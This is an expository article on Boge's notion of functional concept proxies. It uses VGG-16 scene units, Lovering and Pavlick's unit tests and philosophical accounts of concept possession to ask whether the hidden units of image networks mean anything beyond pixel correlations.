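# Functional Concept Proxies: Pixel Correlations and Meanings in Explanations of Image Networks

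## Two explanations of what an image network does

An image network is an artificial neural network that works on pictures, for example by sorting photographs into categories or producing new ones. A computer adjusts millions of numbers inside the network until its outputs are good enough. Because no person wrote the network's rules, people then have to find out how it works. A common way to explain it is to give its inner parts meanings, so that one part stands for snow and another for trees. On a rival view, statistics about pixels explain the same behaviour and the meanings are not needed. The term *functional concept proxy* comes from this dispute. *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) introduced it for something inside a network that plays the role of a concept in some tasks but not in others.

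*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) studies a VGG-16 network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, including "bedroom", "runway" and "ski resort". Suppose the network labels a photograph of chalets under a white slope "ski resort", and we want to explain why.

Here is one answer. The network contains units for snow, mountains, houses and trees. The photograph shows all of these, so the units became active, and together they raised the score for "ski resort". (These four are in fact the units whose removal does most damage to the network's accuracy on ski resorts.)

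Another explanation is that, in the training photographs, certain arrangements of pixel values, perhaps broad pale areas below a dark jagged edge, appeared with the label "ski resort" much more often than with other labels. Training tuned the network to that regularity, and the new photograph contains similar arrangements.

Both answers sound right, and they need not disagree about any number inside the network. But only one of them needs the word "snow".

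### From pixels to a label

A computer stores a photograph as an array of numbers. Each pixel of a colour picture takes three numbers, for red, green and blue, so a picture of 100 by 100 pixels takes 30,000 (Hanada, 2026, *Deep Learning for Physicists*). VGG-16 takes in pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers, and outputs 365 numbers, one for each scene label.

The network is therefore a function, usually written f<sub>θ</sub>(x), where x is the pixel values and θ is the parameters, the adjustable numbers that control what the function does with x. Training determines the parameters using labelled examples (VGG-16 was trained on 1.8 million photographs, each with one scene label) and a loss function, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the right labels. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The engineers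 then test the network on photographs they held back, because a network could score perfectly on the training set by memorising it.

The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy. The network's last step rescales its 365 scores so that they are all positive and add up to one. The loss for a photograph is −ln q, where q is the rescaled score for the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 when q is 0.9 and 2.3 when q is 0.1.

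This choice of loss has a consequence that matters for the whole dispute. Imagine a group of photographs so alike that the network gives them all the same output, and suppose that 80% of them carry the label "ski resort" and the rest some other label. If the network gives "ski resort" a share of q and the other label 1 − q, its average loss on the group is

−0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q).

The cross-entropy is 0.93 at q = 0.99 and 0.69 at q = 0.5. Its minimum is 0.50, at q = 0.8, which is the frequency of the label in the group. In general, according to *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), cross-entropy is lowest when the network's output distribution equals the true distribution of labels. That is why textbooks such as *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) treat a classifier's outputs as estimates of the conditional probability of the label given the pixels.

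Hardly any photograph occurs twice in a training set, so the network can estimate a frequency only by treating different photographs alike. Its way of grouping them may work badly on pictures unlike the ones it was trained on.

The training photographs had scene labels but no lists of the objects in them. Because the loss depends only on pixels and scene labels, some explanation of a classifier in those terms is always available. But the loss doesn't determine how the network gets from pixels to labels. Very different computations can produce the same probabilities, and the explanation in terms of snow is a claim about the computation.

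VGG-16 computes in layers. The first layer computes new arrays of numbers from the pixels, and each later layer works on the output of the one before it. There are thirteen convolutional layers, followed by three layers that produce the scores. Units between the input and the output are called hidden. In a convolutional layer, a hidden unit is a small filter that slides over the whole array. At each position, it multiplies the numbers in a small patch by its own weights and adds up the results. If the sum is positive, the unit passes it on; otherwise it passes on zero. The number it passes on is its activation at that position. The last convolutional layer has 512 units, each with a 14 by 14 grid of positions, so one photograph gives 196 activations per unit.

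A "snow unit" is a unit whose activations tend to be high where the photograph shows snow. In the network, the unit has weights and a place in a layer, and researchers add the name afterwards.

### Classifiers and generators

A generator does the reverse, turning a list of random numbers into a picture. The generators discussed here are part of generative adversarial networks, or GANs. In a GAN, a second network learns to tell generated pictures from real photographs, and training adjusts the generator until the second network does badly at this.

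Generators have hidden units too, and researchers name them in much the same way, but the names mean something different. When a classifier receives a photograph of a tree, the photograph causes the tree unit to activate. A generator's units activate before there is any picture, so, as Bau and colleagues point out, a unit is part of the computation that puts an object in the image and cannot be detecting one already there.

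The two kinds of network also differ in what their layers must contain. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) observe in *GAN Dissection* that a generator's layer must hold the information needed to work out which objects the picture will show, because the later layers make the picture from that layer's activations alone. A classifier's layers can discard information that does not help with the label, and later layers cannot recover that information from them. An argument about a generator therefore needs an extra step before it applies to a classifier. This matters for Boge's central argument, which he first made about a generator.

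### Four claims about snow

Someone who reports that a classifier "represents snow" may have any of four things in mind:

1. The activations carry information about snow.
2. A particular unit's activation correlates with snow.
3. That unit affects the output.
4. That unit means snow.

The word "representation" covers all of them. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, notes that machine-learning researchers often use it for any internal activation, while philosophers of cognitive science require much more. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, sort the uses of the word in philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, and they also distinguish carrying information from being used.

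Information is the least demanding of the four. Activations carry information about snow if they depend on it statistically, so that knowing them would help a person guess whether the photograph contains snow. The raw pixels also carry this information. Similarly, Baker and colleagues remark that signals from the human retina contain the information that a chair is there, though in a form that needs much further processing. To check for information in a network, researchers usually train a small second model, called a probe, to predict snow from the activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is there in a form that the probe can extract, but this doesn't show whether the network uses it.

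A correlation between snow and one unit is more informative because it locates the information, which could instead be spread over hundreds of units, none of which tracks snow closely. But it does not show what the unit represents. Snow in photographs tends to come with whiteness, smooth surfaces and outdoor light, and a unit that correlates with snow will correlate with those as well. Neuroscience has long had this problem. Certain cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. Such a cell could represent an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects or a bit of texture, and Baker and colleagues point out that correlation alone does not rule out any of these.

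To show that a unit affects the output, a researcher has to change its activation, leave the rest of the network alone, and see whether the label changes. Probing cannot replace this test. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), experimenters can decode an object's category from broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those parts predict how people categorise the object.

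Image networks show the same gap between what a probe can read and what affects the output, and it occurs in both directions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes an experiment on vision transformers given the task of counting objects. These networks cut a picture into patches and keep a separate list of activations for each. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the object patches with high accuracy, but replacing those activations no longer changed the network's answer. In the middle layers, replacing the activations did change the answer, although the probe recovered little about the count there. Some recent methods therefore start from the effects on the output. For instance, *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander and Alaoui, 2026) analyses image classifiers by what the hidden units contribute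 to the output, which the activations alone do not reveal.

Saying that the unit *means* snow, rather than that it correlates with snow, mainly adds the possibility of error. Harding lists three conditions for saying that part of a network represents a property: it carries information about the property, the network uses that information for its task, and the part could in principle misrepresent the property. Suppose the snow unit's activation is high for a photograph of a white sand dune. This is an error if the unit means snow, but if the unit merely correlates with snow, the dune is only an exception to an imperfect correlation. Baker and colleagues give a parallel from the brain. Suppose an area that responds to faces responds in the same way to electrical outlets that look like faces. Judged only by the information it carries, the area stands for "face or face-like thing", so its response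 to the outlets is not a mistake.

The usual proposal is that the task sets the standard of error. Roughly, an activation misrepresents the dune if it leads the later layers to treat the dune as snow, and the network's performance typically suffers as a result. This is sensible, but it does not obviously show that the unit means "snow". If the unit means "wide pale area", its activation represents the dune correctly, and the error occurs in the later layers, which produce the label "ski resort" from a pale area. The activations and the wrong label are the same on both readings.

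Knowing a part's effects does not remove this sort of doubt. Biologists have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain responds to moving dark spots and drives strikes at prey, but Baker and colleagues report that researchers still debate exactly what its activity represents.

### Vehicle and content

Philosophers distinguish between a *vehicle*, the thing that does the representing, and its *content*, what it represents. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the terrain is the content. In a classifier, the vehicle might be a single unit or a direction, which is a particular weighted combination of many units. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes how confidence in a neat match between units and properties has weakened as networks have grown, and many researchers now look for directions instead.

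Interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside networks, tends to use the word "feature" both for parts of a network and for properties of its input. Williams's essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* (2024) collects examples, some of them from a single well-known paper on image networks. That paper describes features as "connected by weights", which places them inside the network, but it also mentions neurons for "dog related features, including heads", which are parts of the dog. From here on, "feature" means a property of the input, such as the dog's head.

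The distinction explains why experiments that switch units off have not ended the argument. Such an experiment acts on a vehicle. Setting the snow unit to zero changes the number that the next layer computes with, whatever that number meant. If the network then fails on ski resorts, the unit mattered. Showing that it mattered *as a sign of snow*, and not as a sign of pale smooth areas, takes a further argument.

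### Boge's thesis

Bau and colleagues had raised a version of the question in 2018. They asked whether the objects in generated pictures arise as "pure pixel patterns without any explicit representation of objects", or whether the generator has internal variables that correspond to the objects people see. They also asked whether any such variables cause the objects to appear or only correlate with them. They looked for units that matched objects such as trees and doors, and found that forcing tree units off made trees disappear and forcing door units on made doors appear. This comes close to answering the question as they had put it, because it shows that the variables exist and have effects.

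Boge accepts those results but concludes that such networks have functional concept proxies, not concepts. In his view, their hidden units can play a concept's causal roles within a range of tasks, but this is not sufficient reason to credit the units with content. He holds that the network's behaviour can "equally well be explained by learned statistical correlations between pixel-patterns".

The 2018 question contrasted pixel patterns with internal variables, but Boge's position allows for both. Internal variables exist and affect the output, and they track patterns of pixels. In the ski resort case, he can therefore accept the information, the correlation and the effect, and still resist the claim that the unit means snow. The argument depends on the phrase "equally well", which compares two explanations. A defender of meanings has to find something about the network's behaviour that "snow"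 explains and the pixel patterns do not.

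## What it takes to have a concept

An explanation in terms of "snow" might account for what a network can do with snow besides labelling ski resorts, while one in terms of pixel patterns might not. Philosophers who study animal minds have a similar problem. An animal that reliably picks out one sort of thing may have a concept of it or may only be reacting to a stimulus, and these philosophers have proposed several ways to tell which. The example from here on is a classifier with a hidden unit that activates strongly for photographs of dogs, and the question is whether the classifier has the concept "dog".

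Some standards for having a concept settle in advance whether an image classifier has any. The philosopher Donald Davidson, as Battaglino (2013) explains in *Dominio conceptual en criaturas sin lenguaje*, held that having a belief requires having the concept of belief, and that having that concept requires language. The classifier has no language, so it does not meet this standard, whatever is inside it. At the other extreme, having the concept of a dog is just telling dogs from everything else and responding to them all in the same way. The classifier meets this standard, but so do very simple creatures with rigid behaviour. Battaglino gives the example of how ants respond to their dead.

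Boge rejects demanding standards because they would exclude networks "by fiat". He finds it more interesting to ask whether networks fall short of a modest standard, which also helps his case because failing a lenient test is more damaging. On his account, concepts are fairly stable, revisable representations with at least a minimal meaning, and we posit them to explain what people and other animals manage to do. He does not require consciousness, although he thinks it sometimes matters, for example when someone works out a fact about triangles by picturing one. He draws the account from several philosophers, who do not all require the same abilities.

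### Recombination

Elisabeth Camp (2009), whose view Boge reports, imagines a dog that treats a second dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, and always treats a third dog as a threat. One fixed reaction to each dog would not explain why its treatment of the second changes. The first dog seems to have separate representations of the two dogs and of the two roles, and to combine them in different ways.

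Camp considers the view that "any representational abilities that can be systematically recombined" are conceptual. Boge thinks this condition may be too weak and adds another from Camp, that a creature with concepts can represent things it is not currently facing. Many animals do this when they represent what is at a distant place and get there by a route they have never taken.

Recombination requires that whatever represents dogs in the classifier can combine with representations of other things, such as being wet or lying on a sofa, even in combinations missing from the training photographs. Nothing about a classifier prevents this. But an ordinary classifier fails the requirement of independence from the present stimulus, however well it recognises dogs, because it is built so that its dog unit has no activation until somebody supplies a picture. A generator's units need no picture, but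 being activated by random numbers is hardly the same as thinking of an absent dog.

Some philosophers reject the requirement. Quilty-Dunn argues that concepts are just representations of a certain sort and that having them takes no particular mental ability. If so, the classifier's dependence on pictures is no evidence that it lacks concepts. Shea (2022), in *Concepts as plug play devices*, is closer to Camp and holds that using concepts to think about what to do, with no stimulus to prompt the thought, is just as important as using them to categorise. Shea also points out that research has concentrated on categorising because experimenters design their studies so that people can respond to a stimulus. Tests of image classifiers nearly always have the same design.

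### The parrot Alex

The next account started from work with Alex, an African Grey parrot who could name more than 80 kinds of object in English. In *Acquisition of the same/different concept by an African Grey parrot*, Pepperberg (1987) showed him pairs of objects and asked "What's same?" or "What's different?" He had to answer with the correct category, which was "color", "shape" or "mah-mah", his word for matter. The training objects were red, green or blue, triangular or square, and made of wood or rawhide. Pepperberg then tested him on pairs in which each object differed from the training objects in at least one respect. Some were made of materials such as wool or clay, and he had seen them only briefly on a laboratory shelf. Pepperberg reports that Alex answered correctly in 96 of 113 trials, or 85%, whereas guessing among the three words would be right about a third of the time.

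Newen and Bartels (2007), in *Animal minds and the possession of concepts*, used Pepperberg's work with the parrot Alex to set a standard for having concepts that does not depend on language. The evidence that matters most to them is that Alex, shown a round green object, would answer "green" to "What color?" and "round" to "What shape?" He saw the same object both times, and Bartels and May (2015), in *Conceptuality as a demarcation criterion for knowledge-that versus knowledge-how*, stress that the question determined which property he picked out.

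The standard Battaglino sets out requires an animal to represent an object as distinct from its properties and to represent more than one property of the same object. These representations must be fairly stable and not depend on the immediate stimulus alone. The last condition is a *minimal semantic net*. To have the concept "red", an animal must represent red as a colour and have some other concepts that contrast with red.

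According to Boge, the smallest such net contains "red", a second colour such as "green", and two contrasting properties of another kind, such as "round" and "square". Either colour can go with either shape, which gives four combinations, but nothing can be red and green all over or both round and square. In *Towards an epistemic logic of concepts*, Hötte and Müller (2006) formally state a similar condition, that whoever has a concept must also represent a "sibling" and a "cousin" of it. Green would be a sibling of red, and round presumably a cousin.

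Knowing many names is not enough to have a concept. A dog called Rico could learn the names of up to 200 objects, but Battaglino reports that Newen and Bartels count this only as a skill at identifying particular things, because it doesn't show that Rico sorted them into classes. By the same reasoning, adding more labels to a classifier does not bring it closer to having concepts.

Newen and Bartels require less independence from the stimulus than Camp does. The green object was in front of Alex the whole time, and they require only that something besides the object determine which of its properties he reports.

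The classifier could meet much of this standard. It may well have activations that separate dogs from cats and others that separate black from white, and these could vary independently. But the picture is its only input, so nothing can specify which property to report, as Pepperberg's question does. In effect, the output is always an answer to "What kind of thing is this?" A network that took a question as input along with the picture would not have this limitation.

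Some philosophers would deny that even Alex has concepts. Nelson (2020), in *What Frege asked Alex the Parrot*, discusses Robert Brandom's comparison of parrots with thermostats. Brandom argues that neither grasps how one concept implies another, so a parrot's utterances do not express concepts. By that standard, no score on Pepperberg's tests could show that a parrot or a network has concepts.

Newen and Bartels also say that a system meets the standard if its behaviour can be "explained in the most fruitful way" by crediting it with these abilities. But Boge claims that pixel correlations explain a network's behaviour "equally well". If they do, we have no reason under this standard to credit the network with a concept, so we cannot use the account to settle the dispute without first deciding whether Boge's claim is true.

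It does suggest when a concept is useful in an explanation, though. To explain Alex's answers by links between stimuli and responses, we would need a link for every combination of object and question, including combinations that were new to him. Saying that he represents colours and shapes explains all of these answers. A concept adds much less to the explanation of a classifier that answers only one question.

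### Changing the skill itself

In *Associative Engines* (1993), which deals directly with neural networks, Andy Clark argued that a network does not have concepts just because people can interpret it in terms of them. It must also be capable of "structure-transforming generalisations", which involve a "systematic adaptation of the original problem-solving capacity" to a new kind of case. Recognising a breed that was missing from the training photographs would not be enough, because it applies an existing skill to a new example without changing the skill.

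Suppose the dog classifier now has to find dogs that are missing a leg. Someone who has the concept "dog" knows that dogs normally have four legs and can take on the new task almost at once. The classifier may have learned to recognize dogs by their faces and fur, without connecting dogs to a number of legs. Engineers could train it on thousands of labelled photographs of three-legged dogs, but success after that would show only that it can learn a second task from scratch. Boge uses Clark's idea in much the same way. A network may never learn how "dog" depends on "leg", "fur" and "ears", and it then fails when a new situation requires that connection.

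One of the weaker steps in Boge's argument is his further doubt that the usual training can produce such flexibility. He reasons that training minimises a single loss function fixed in advance, while a concept can keep gaining links to other concepts indefinitely, as when a student's idea of epigenetics develops over a course.

A single loss function can reward many different abilities if the examples are varied enough. Language models, for example, learn to translate, do arithmetic and write programs largely by being trained to predict the next word. But the objection does show that training on a narrow task, such as assigning one of 365 labels to a photograph, does little to make a network connect dogs with anything the labels don't depend on.

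Clark was optimistic about networks. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had argued in 1988 that thought is systematic: anyone who can think that the dog is wet and the cat is asleep can also think that the cat is wet and the dog is asleep. They held that networks could explain this only by implementing a system of symbols. Clark replied that a network might acquire systematicity by learning, as "a knowledge-driven achievement" (quoted in Green 1994). It might do this by learning a public language, which is itself systematic. Stich (1994) notes in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism* that Clark admitted this suggestion was not a proof.

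Stich's more basic complaint is that Clark never says what he means by "representation". A network's activations change gradually during training, and without a definition we can't tell when they begin to represent dogs, whether they represent dogs better as the network's accuracy rises, or when they misrepresent one. The same complaint applies to any account that defines concepts by what their owner can do with representations, because such an account assumes that the owner has some.

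### Fodor's conditions

Fodor's *Concepts: Where Cognitive Science Went Wrong* (1998) sets five conditions for concepts, which Lovering and Pavlick (2022) quote in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*. Concepts must work as mental causes and effects. They must apply to things in the world. They must be constituents of thoughts and of one another, so that "brown dog" gets its meaning from "brown" and "dog". Many of them must be learned. They must also be public, so two people who share a concept have the same type of concept.

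This is stricter than the modest accounts about how a concept is built into thought, but more lenient about how it connects to other concepts. As an atomist, Fodor denied that a concept's content depends on those connections. *Atomism pluralism and conceptual content* (2020) points out that, on an atomist view, the concept "watch" could play "an almost arbitrarily bizarre role in one's beliefs and inferences" and still be the concept "watch".

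The accounts can therefore disagree about the same network. A network might represent dogs in exactly the same way whether they are brown, wet or asleep, and build combinations such as "brown dog" from that representation, but have no representation of cats and not treat dogs as a kind of animal. Fodor's atomism allows that this network could have the concept "dog". Newen and Bartels would say it does not have the concept, because it lacks the semantic net.

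A network might answer all sorts of questions about new dogs even though its activations for "dog" differ slightly with every setting. Clark would be content with this, since he counted such sensitivity to context among the attractions of neural networks. Stich mentions Clark's standard example, a network by Paul Smolensky that has no single way of representing coffee because the representation varies with the scene the coffee is in. For Fodor this is a serious problem, because in his view the same "dog" has to occur in every thought about dogs.

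### Testing vision models against Fodor

Lovering and Pavlick turned part of Fodor's list into tests for vision models. They did not test for learning, which hardly anyone disputes in networks, and they did not claim that passing the tests is enough to have concepts.

"Functional Concept Proxies" uses simple generated pictures in 18 classes with made-up names such as "dax" and "blick". Each class combines one of three layouts (horizontal, vertical or ring), one of three shapes (rectangle, oval or polygon) and one of two outlines (clean or fuzzy). A dax, for example, is a horizontal arrangement of ovals with clean outlines. Each class has 1,000 training pictures.

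Lovering and Pavlick tested five models. One had already learned to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Two came from CLIP, a system trained to match pictures with captions. The other two started from random parameters and learned only from the new pictures. The researchers then trained simple linear classifiers on each model's final activations. They trained some to name the class and others, called probes, to detect a single property such as "vertical".

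"Functional Concept Proxies" first tests whether the right visual properties determine the label, by changing one property of a picture at a time and checking that the label changes accordingly. The models were right about 98% of the time. In a harder version, each class had its own colour in 99% of the training pictures. On new pictures where colour no longer went with class, the pretrained models were still right about 75% of the time, against 5.6% for guessing.

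The second test checked whether a probe that learned to detect "vertical" from ovals alone would also work on rectangles. It did about 75% of the time when it had learned from one class per property, and more often when it had learned from many. So the activations for "vertical" are largely the same whatever the shape, which is roughly what Fodor requires of a constituent.

For the third test, Lovering and Pavlick removed one kind of property from the activations and checked whether the others remained. To remove layout, for example, their method finds the direction that best separates the three layouts and removes the activations' variation along it. Afterwards the probes could no longer distinguish the layouts but could usually still identify shapes and outlines. When the probes were trained on only one class per property, removing one property sometimes damaged another.

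All five models failed the fourth test, which concerned causes. With layout removed, a model should confuse classes that differ only in layout and get the layout right about a third of the time, but the models did far better than that. Removing more directions did not help, because performance fell for every property.

This could mean that the labels do not depend on the parts. The final activations might contain a separate representation of "dax" as a whole, alongside "horizontal" and "oval", and the classifier that names the class might use only that representation. But the removal method could equally be at fault, because it removes only information that a linear classifier can detect and, in the main results, only one direction of that information. Lovering and Pavlick say they cannot tell whether the representation is flawed or the removal failed.

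They also looked in earlier layers for the missing causal link between properties and classes. The properties became readable at an earlier layer than the classes did, as one would expect if the network built classes out of properties. But a network that builds "dax" from "oval" should also call a dax a blick when it mistakes the ovals for rectangles. In most of the models, property errors and class errors on individual pictures were largely unrelated until the final layer. This is inconclusive, though, because a probe and a classifier that are both guessing will disagree whether or not they rely on the same representation.

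If the models had clearly passed all four tests, that would have been good evidence that they compute with reusable parts. But Boge could have accepted every result, because the results would not have shown that a part means "vertical". In these pictures, being vertical is just a certain arrangement of pixels.

### Pictures with questions

When Boge was writing, Google was preparing to give its language model PaLM inputs other than text. He allowed that such multimodal systems could make it "a lot more defensible" to credit networks with concepts. Models that take a photograph and a written question are now in everyday use.

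Models that answer questions about images avoid both objections that an ordinary classifier faces because of how it is built. As with Pepperberg's questions to Alex, the user's question can determine which property the model reports, so the same photograph of a dog can get the answer "brown" or "asleep". Such a model can also answer questions about dogs without a photograph, which at least weakens the complaint that its representations depend on the present stimulus. If it does as well as Alex on objects that are new to it, then by Newen and Bartels's standard it has much the same claim to concepts as Alex.

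Pepperberg knew which objects Alex had handled, but it is hard to know which combinations are new to a model trained on a huge number of captioned pictures. Its training data may include many blue dogs on skateboards, so a correct answer about one is weak evidence that the model combined "blue", "dog" and "skateboard" itself. A better test would keep certain combinations out of the training data, then interfere with the activations for "blue" and "dog" separately to see whether each intervention changes the answer as expected.

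Learning from captions does not seem to guarantee success on the second part. In Lovering and Pavlick's experiment, pretraining with captions or category labels clearly helped only when misleading colours were present, and the caption-trained CLIP models failed the causal test along with the rest. But these were image encoders from 2022 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence about what larger models do when they answer questions.

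How much this matters depends on how "concept" is defined. In *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, Shea treats it as a theoretical term that can be defined narrowly, as whatever allows general-purpose combination, or richly, to include working memory and control over one's own thinking. Some computational systems could meet the narrow definition. Shea thinks a richer kind of thinking may depend on combining different sorts of representation into one overall picture of a situation, and leaves open whether AI systems are close to this or very far from it.

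Multimodal systems therefore weaken Boge's verdict without overturning it. They remove his easiest grounds for denying concepts to networks, but only for systems with the extra input. An ordinary classifier still has no input through which someone could ask it a second question about the dog.

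## What a functional concept proxy is

An ordinary image classifier can do no more with dogs than label them, but it may label them as well as a person who has the concept "dog". Boge wanted a term for whatever inside the network makes this possible, and he wanted the term to acknowledge the success without implying that the network has a concept. He defines a functional concept proxy, or FCP, in three steps.

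### The three steps

If a colleague votes for you at a company meeting, they can do there what you would have done, but they don't take over the rest of your job. Boge defines proxies in general along these lines. Given a set of contexts C, x is a proxy for y relative to C if and only if x occupies the same roles as y in every context in C, but not in some context outside C. Something that could replace y in every context would therefore not be a proxy for it.

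Boge proposes that a concept's roles are causal, unlike your colleague's legal role at the meeting. When you see certain shapes and movements, your concept "dog" leads you to say "look, that cute dog over there", and to infer that calling out "sit" might work. A *functional* proxy for y plays all of y's causal roles in every context in C. Boge quotes Salmon (2012) on Alzheimer's disease as evidence that a single concept has effects in many tasks. Patients do badly at naming things, sorting them, matching words to pictures and giving definitions, and they tend to miss the same items across tasks. We would expect this if all the tasks drew on one concept and the disease had damaged it.

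In the last step, the contexts become cognitive tasks, such as sorting things into given classes, finding new classes or generalising from examples. y becomes a concept in Boge's modest sense, which is a fairly stable, revisable mental representation that we posit to explain what its owner can do. Given a set of tasks T, x is an FCP relative to T if and only if x plays all the same causal roles as y in every task in T, but not in at least one task outside T.

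Something is therefore an FCP only relative to a set of tasks. If a unit is an FCP relative to ten tasks, it is also one relative to any three of them, because it still plays the concept's role in those three and the task it fails is still outside the set. It is not an FCP relative to any set that includes the failed task.

### A dog unit and three tasks

Take the classifier with the dog unit again, and consider three tasks:

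- **Labelling:** decide whether a photograph shows a dog.
- **Locating:** mark the part of the photograph where the dog is.
- **Hidden legs:** given a dog whose back half is behind a sofa, report how many legs it has.

For labelling, a researcher can check that the unit's activation raises the score for "dog" and that the score falls sharply when she sets the unit to zero. For locating, she can add a simple program that draws a box around the positions where the activation is high, since a convolutional unit has a separate activation for each position. In a person, the concept "dog" does the same two jobs, leading from the sight of the dog to the word and to pointing at the right place.

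Counting the dog's legs is a harder task, because two are hidden behind the sofa and a person infers them from the concept "dog". Suppose engineers add an output for the number of legs, and it gives two for this photograph. The unit is active because the dog's head is in full view, but its activation has no effect on the leg count. The unit is then an FCP for "dog" relative to labelling and locating. If the output had been four, and had dropped to two when the engineers switched the unit off, the unit would have played the concept's role in counting legs too. A critic would then have to find another task the unit fails to show that it is only a proxy.

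Without the extra output, the classifier would fail simply because it has no way to output a number of legs. That shouldn't count against it, just as being unable to speak doesn't show that a person lacks concepts. Boge looks for failures that show either that the unit lacks links to other concept-like representations or that it has links to things that have no meaning.

The same unit could pass the test in Freiesleben's (2023) *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*. There, part of a model represents a learned concept if it activates for instances of the concept, and if removing or manipulating it removes or changes the concept's role in the prediction. Labelling alone could satisfy both conditions, though Freiesleben doubts that many single units in real networks do. But Freiesleben uses "represents" as we do when we say that the letter *m* represents mass in Newton's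 law of gravity, and representation in this sense requires nothing mental. So one philosopher can say that the unit represents the concept "dog" and the other that it is only a proxy for the concept, even if they agree about everything the unit does.

### The earlier definition

Boge had defined the term differently in *B1 Progress Report*, the slides for a research project. There, an FCP plays all the causal roles that a contentful state plays in human reasoning, for the tasks in T, but is "otherwise distinguished" from that state in further defining properties. For example, the FCP lacks the human state's connection to conscious mental representations.

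Under the definition in the slides, if a network matched people on every task anyone could think of, its internal states would still be FCPs as long as they had no link to consciousness, and no test of its behaviour could show otherwise. The published definition drops the clause about consciousness and requires a failure in some task instead.

Lacking consciousness can still matter, but only as a possible reason why a network fails tasks like Boge's triangle example, where someone reasons from a mental picture. If we judge such a task by the answers, a network that got them right without a mental picture would pass. The change therefore improves his thesis by making it easier to refute, but it also makes the definition a little harder to apply, because somebody now has to find the task.

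### What an FCP is not

In statistics, a proxy variable stands in for something nobody can measure directly. Economists, for instance, use answers to test questions as proxies for financial literacy. In one model from Millimet and Paloyo's *On the (Mis)Use of Composite Indices* (2026), each answer is z = x* + u, where x* is financial literacy and u is everything else that affects the answer, such as effort or lucky guesses. They prove that if researchers replace x* in a regression with a weighted sum of such answers, no choice of weights guarantees that all the estimates will approach the true values as the data grow.

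A dog unit is similarly impure, since its activation may depend partly on lawns and leads. But a test score stands in for literacy only in the economist's reasoning. Changing a score in her spreadsheet doesn't affect the person's finances, whereas setting the dog unit to zero changes what the network does.

An FCP is also different from a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions, such as the real world. Freiesleben cites the well-known example of a network that tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. That shortcut is a rule about snow, while an FCP would be something inside the network. An FCP also need not depend on a shortcut. For example, a dog unit could respond to the shape of dogs' heads, work in every kind of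 photograph, and still not help answer the question about hidden legs.

The two can overlap, though. If labelling wolves on snow and labelling wolves on grass are separate tasks, a unit that responds to snow could be an FCP for "wolf" relative to the first task. Boge divides tasks this finely, since he counts a slight change to a picture as a slight change to the task.

It is harder to separate FCPs from concepts that no human has. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, counts any coherent, reusable unit of information in a network as a concept, whether or not people have a description for it. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) proposes inventing new words for such concepts. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes extracting new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against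 itself. The researchers checked that they could teach each concept to another AI system, then used puzzles to test whether four top grandmasters could learn it too.

Boge allows that a network's FCPs may let it succeed at tasks where people fail with the concepts they have. He says that FCPs are "simply different from concepts", and not generally inferior to them. But his definition compares an FCP with a mental representation that explains its owner's abilities, and perhaps nobody had the relevant representation before the grandmasters saw the puzzles. The definition still works if an FCP is compared with a concept that somebody *could* have. What AlphaZero had would then be an FCP if it played that concept's role in choosing moves but not, say, in explaining them. If it played the whole role, it would be a concept that people had not yet acquired.

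Finally, an FCP is not the mechanism that realises a concept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), philosophers distinguish a role from whatever fills it. In the standard example, a certain kind of nerve activity fills the role of pain in humans. If some pattern of brain activity fills the whole role of "dog" in you, it isn't a proxy for your concept, because no part of the role is left unfilled.

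Part of that pattern, however, can be an FCP. Suppose one group of your neurons is enough for labelling dogs but plays no part in your inferences about legs. By the definition, the group is an FCP for "dog" relative to labelling, even though you have the concept. So finding an FCP in a network doesn't show that the network lacks the concept. To conclude that it does, we would also need reason to think that no larger pattern of activations plays the concept's full role.

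### The referee's cases

An anonymous referee asked Boge whether some much simpler systems would have FCPs. One was a linear regression, which makes a prediction by multiplying each variable by a fitted weight and adding up the results. The referee asked whether a regression with socio-economic status as one of its variables has an FCP for it. "Presumably yes", Boge replied, "but because we have put it in by hand." He gave much the same answer about whether an automatic door with an electric eye has an FCP for "person". He thought that if engineers trained the door by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for good results, it might conceivably develop FCPs for things they had not designed it to recognise, but he would want evidence of this.

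These answers show how little it takes to have an FCP. Functionalist definitions of mental states have a similar problem. Ned Block worried that a loose enough definition would apply to systems with no mind, such as the economy of Bolivia. This is less of a problem for Boge, who calls his definition "deliberately permissive", because an FCP isn't supposed to be mental. But because the definition is so permissive, we learn very little about a network from hearing that it has an FCP.

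The referee also asked about a support vector machine, a program that classifies data by finding a boundary between two groups, here dogs and everything else. Boge regards it as a kind of shallow neural network. He thinks it could develop FCPs, even for ears and tails, but knows of no evidence that any such machine has. He also says an FCP doesn't have to be an identifiable part, such as a hidden unit. We can posit one to account for a system's performance, as we posit concepts in animals. That seems reasonable, but if we haven't found the part, we can't switch it off to test what it does, so the FCP's causal role is itself a hypothesis.

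The hardest case is SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's early AI program, which moved simulated blocks and discussed them with a user. SHRDLU could work out what the word "it" referred to, and could answer "can a pyramid be supported by a block?" by finding an example. Boge is willing to grant that SHRDLU had FCPs but doubts that it developed them.

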